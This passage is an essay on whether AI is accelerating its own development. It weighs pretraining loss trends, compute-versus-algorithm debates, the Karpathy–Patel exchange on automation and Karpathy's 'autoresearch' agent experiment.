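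OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so loss is the measure to watch. He gave figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own software that they had not trained on. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A year at the old rate would cut perplexity by 2%, and a year at the new rate would cut it by 14%. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies spend more on training, would have suggested a slowdown.

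Loss is hard to game and, unlike many benchmarks, still useful, but it leaves out a great deal. It doesn't measure what a model gains when companies use reinforcement learning after pretraining to teach it to solve problems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while AI improved enormously. It also mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

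The long flat stretch suggests a more ordinary explanation for the steep one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that came out around March as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its human researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power that was already available but had lacked a working method. A seven-fold acceleration would then partly reflect how little progress came before it.

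Capability scores haven't shown a matching break. As a possible explanation, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a perfectly measured fall in loss wouldn't show whether people or AI had improved pretraining. Pachocki himself expects AI's main effect on pretraining to come later, perhaps as soon as 2027.

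Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is fewer than outsiders had usually guessed.

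This matters for the loop because AI can improve algorithms much more quickly than anyone can build data centres. If nearly all progress had come from bigger computers, automating research would have little to speed up. But Kaplan's figures cover only the final training of each model, not the experiments before it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his account is as consistent with Epoch's worry about bottlenecks as with Forethought's hopes for software.

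A laboratory could test the loop more directly by keeping its staff and chips constant for a year and seeing whether its models improved faster and faster. No company in a race will do that voluntarily, but a chip shortage might create similar conditions.

### Karpathy and Patel

Arguing with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, automated part of a programmer's job, and so did code editors and search engines. Programmers used each of these to build the next. Karpathy had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and couldn't find it, because such technologies spread gradually and growth stayed at about 2% a year. He expected growth to stay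 at about the same rate with AI. He thought an intelligence explosion had already been under way for a long time.

Patel disagreed because AI that could do everything a person does would itself be labour, whereas earlier inventions made workers more productive. He said it would be like adding billions of people who could start companies and invent things. Karpathy answered that computers had taken over labour too, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump without precedent. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution was a precedent, since growth had gone from almost nothing to about 2%.

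Karpathy is right that the feedback is old, but the steady growth he relies on has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors. By the 2010s, chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate. Better chips couldn't do that research, so companies kept up the pace by hiring more scientists. If AI could do the scientists' work, companies could add researchers as fast as they could add chips, and there would be no obvious reason for growth to stay at 2%.

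The weak point in Patel's argument is the word "everything". As long as people have to do some of the work, each new AI system is another tool like a compiler, and we should expect Karpathy's smooth curve. Economic growth can't settle the dispute soon, because AI research is a small part of the economy and could speed up several times over before anyone noticed in the national accounts.

Karpathy's view of the tools, at least, changed quickly. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In March 2026 he released "autoresearch", a small program in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss falls, and tries again. He reported that about 20 of the agent's changes together cut training time by about 11% for a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. A person wrote the instructions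 and chose the goal, so this is still automation of the kind he described on the podcast. But unlike any compiler, the agent was doing the work of a junior researcher.

METR lists both men among those who use "self-improvement" for any feedback, so they don't disagree about whether the loop exists. Pethokoukis, another progress writer, wrote in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (May 2026) that both the evidence for self-improvement and the bottlenecks were real.

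Patel still thought that truly human-like AI would be a break with the past, but he grew more critical of existing AI. In December 2025 he argued that people were using slow diffusion as an excuse for AI's missing abilities. If models really were like employees, he thought, firms would adopt them faster than they hire people, because a model can read all of a company's documents in minutes and carries none of the risk of a bad hire.

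In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the best public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the result covers only pretraining. If the result holds for larger models, an AI that was very good at redesigning models would be working on the smaller source of gains. It could also clean up existing text and write more of its own, but it would still need people to provide records of how they do their jobs.
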